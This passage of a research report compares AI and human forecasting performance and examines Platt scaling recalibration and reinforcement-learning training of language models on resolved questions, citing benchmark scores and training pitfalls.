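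Another problem with the market questions is that the systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than that price. None scored significantly better once he corrected for running 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than staying near the price.

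Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the competing AI systems, or bots, so that the bots can't copy them. The table shows the score of a team of the best bots (usually ten) against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
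| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) explains that the last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still held the top four individual places in the summer. The choice of bots for the team mattered a lot, since a median of all 274 scored −12.1. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually.

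So the best systems and the best people are about equal on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on them. He adds that researchers still need to find out how well it does on less common kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

These rankings don't show whether correction or training works better, because the systems differ in many other ways. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, notes that the most successful systems had combined an ordinary commercial model with a good way of gathering news. As far as its authors knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

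### Platt scaling

One such system is the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. Ten copies of a model search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling:

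log odds of the corrected forecast = a × (log odds of the forecast) + b.

This is the same as the linear-in-log-odds function, with a as the slope γ and b as log δ. When b is zero, it becomes the extremizing formula.

Alur and colleagues needed the correction because language models tend to hedge towards 50%. They suspect this comes from the training that makes chatbots agreeable to users. In one example, the model forecast a 98% chance that a swimmer's world record would survive the next month, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unknown events.

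They set b to zero and a to √3, or about 1.73, which is Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for very large groups. Neyman and Roughgarden's theory doesn't really apply here, since it concerns averaging the forecasts of people with different evidence, not correcting one model's excessive caution. But the factor can't be overfitted to the data because it wasn't derived from them. The table shows Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, on the 0 to 1 scale. The average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140 without correction.

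| Correction | a = √3 | Fitted to the other ForecastBench questions | Fitted to a different set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Any curve that never falls | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line on the probabilities | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient of √3 improved the score by 5.6%, nearly as much as fitting the curve to the benchmark itself. Fitting the curve to a different set of questions improved the score by only 3.2%. A more flexible curve lost almost all of its benefit when the questions changed, which is the usual result of fitting more parameters.

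The AI system scored better than the superforecasters' median, which scored 0.1110, only when the system's forecasts were corrected. Alur and colleagues also tried correcting the superforecasters' forecasts. The best multiplier was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the system. The system with a multiplier of √3 still scored slightly better than the corrected superforecasters, but the difference could be due to chance. The 1.72 is higher than the exponent of 1.32 that the GJP used for its superforecasters, but it was fitted in hindsight to the median of only about eight people per question.

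Another of their examples shows a weakness of the method. The model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over the next month, after noting that it had risen in about 61% of past months. Alur and colleagues count this as hedging, but a forecaster with no other evidence should say about 61%. Platt scaling raises the forecast to 67%. This improved the score because the index did rise, but it moved the forecast away from the base rate for no good reason.

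### When Platt scaling makes forecasts worse

A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that Platt scaling made the Brier score of a newer model, GPT-5.1, 1.7% worse. The newer model may have hedged less, or the questions may have differed. Either way, a correction that helps one forecaster on one set of questions may not help a different forecaster or work on different questions, as the argument over Metaculus's human users also suggested.

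Platt scaling also made GPT-5.1's forecasts less consistent with each other. Yuan and colleagues gave the model groups of related questions whose probabilities should add up to 100%, such as whether a candidate would win, lose or tie. The model's forecasts already broke this rule, and Platt scaling increased the violations by 28%. The problem that Kadane and Fischhoff proved for coherent forecasts evidently affects incoherent ones too.

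Yuan and colleagues instead train a second, smaller model to correct the forecasts. It reads the first model's probabilities and written reasoning for a group of related questions, then gives new probabilities. The training rewards it for accuracy on known outcomes, for consistency, and for staying close to the original forecasts. On questions that appeared after the smaller model's release, the corrections improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Averaging ten runs of the original model improved the score by 6.6%. When the researchers gave the second model only the questions and probabilities, without the written reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the written reasoning, which a recalibration curve does not use.

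A simpler refinement lets the curve differ between kinds of question. ForecastBench draws its questions from nine sources, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of Platt scaling with one shared slope and a separate shift for each source. A penalty keeps the shifts small for sources with little data. This could help with the bond index, since the shift can reflect how often such questions resolve "yes". The paper warns that its tests may be too optimistic, because the data used for fitting included forecasts made on other dates for the same question.

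### Training on resolved questions

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to forecast. The model answers a question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to reason as it did in the better-scoring answers. The outcome must be one the model couldn't have learned from its original training text.

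In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to forecast. They used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 software-generated questions. They gave the model news headlines from before a chosen date, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They trained it on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all came after the last training question had resolved.

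| | Brier score, 0 to 1 scale | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 8.9 points |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 6.2 points |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 9.3 points |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 4.3 points |

The calibration gap is the average difference between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If the gap were the same size at every probability, it would add its square to the Brier score, so narrowing it from 8.9 to 6.2 points would explain about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement. The rest must come mostly from better resolution. Combining seven forecasts accounts for some of that remainder, but another trained version, which the paper doesn't describe as an ensemble, had a Brier score of 0.192.

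A standard version of the algorithm can train a model to give worse probabilities, because it divides the differences in reward on each question by their spread so that every question counts equally. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model has tried answers of 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, 0% scores better by 0.01. If it does happen, 0% scores worse by 0.19. On average, 0% is therefore worse by 0.03. But after the division, a win of 0.01 counts as much as a loss of 0.19, and 0% wins four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

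That is the same incentive as in a contest for rank, and it had the same effect. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 8% without it. The model then sometimes produced garbled text or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a smaller model on about 52,000 questions that software had written from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, so the model had to give both an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. It scored 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model with a chance p of being right gets the highest expected score by reporting q = p, but that score is only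 p², or 0.0025 when p is 5%. With so little reward for guessing, the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added a point for every right answer, which raised the expected score to p + p² without changing the best q. The "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The researchers trained the model on questions from up to April 2025 and tested it on 302 questions from May to August, taken from different news outlets. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model many times its size. All the models did worse on the later months, but the trained ones did better than their untrained versions throughout.

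The model became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science that it hadn't trained on. But it needed to train on both yes-or-no and open questions to improve on both. When the researchers trained it only on yes-or-no questions, it hardly improved on open ones, and training only on open questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

In both studies the researchers collected the news in advance, so training couldn't improve the model's searches. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on unresolved real-world questions, lets it search for itself, and rewards it once the answers are known.

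Testing any of these models on past events is risky, because a search engine may return pages updated since. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results revealed later information, too few to change their system's score much. But when they tried GPT-OSS-120B in the same system, 17% of its searches revealed later information, which made its apparently excellent score meaningless.

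### Using both methods on one model

If training already calibrates a model, Platt scaling should have little left to correct. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of the two methods. Models saw the results of up to 16 related experiments and estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. Half of the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

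Two of the strongest commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were no better than 0.25 because their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with proper scoring rules. The best version scored 0.177 and ranked the hypotheses better than the commercial models. Platt scaling brought the untrained models' calibration close to that of the trained ones, but it can't change how a model ranks the hypotheses.

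Training therefore improved calibration slightly more than Platt scaling did, and it also improved the ranking. Igoe and colleagues don't consider Platt scaling a substitute for training because it needs cases with known answers, though their training used known answers too. When they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

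Recalibration may still be worth trying after training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that Platt scaling improved the calibration of models trained by reinforcement learning on classification tasks. Applying it to models already trained with a reward for calibration tended to give the best results.

Neither study is about world events. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a comparison of training and outside correction with the same model, data and amount of computation. It also describes a correction that uses the text of the question and outperformed training a model to forecast. Like Yuan and colleagues' second model, such a correction can change the order of forecasts, so it can produce some of the improvement that this report has so far credited to training.

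### Which results apply to people

The results on Platt scaling apply fairly directly to people, because the formula needs only a probability, which can come from any forecaster. Platt scaling helped one model and hurt another, which is a good reason to recheck the exponent whenever the forecasters change. The lesson about rewards applies too, since a person who gains by beating rivals on as many questions as possible has the same reason as a model to say 0%.

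The size of the gains from training people does not carry over to language models. Turtel and colleagues' model improved by about 12% and the GJP's volunteers by about 10%, but the similarity is a coincidence. The volunteers spent an hour learning general principles, while the model received only scores on more than 100,000 questions. Its training was closer to practice with feedback, in quantities that no person could manage. The average GJP volunteer answered 65 questions, and someone who saw the results of ten forecasts every day would need 14 years to get through Chandak and colleagues' 52,000.

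Averaging people's forecasts makes them too cautious, even when each person is calibrated, so the average forecast of trained analysts who work separately will probably still need extremizing, which moves it closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging repeated runs of one model causes less of this problem because the runs share most of their knowledge.
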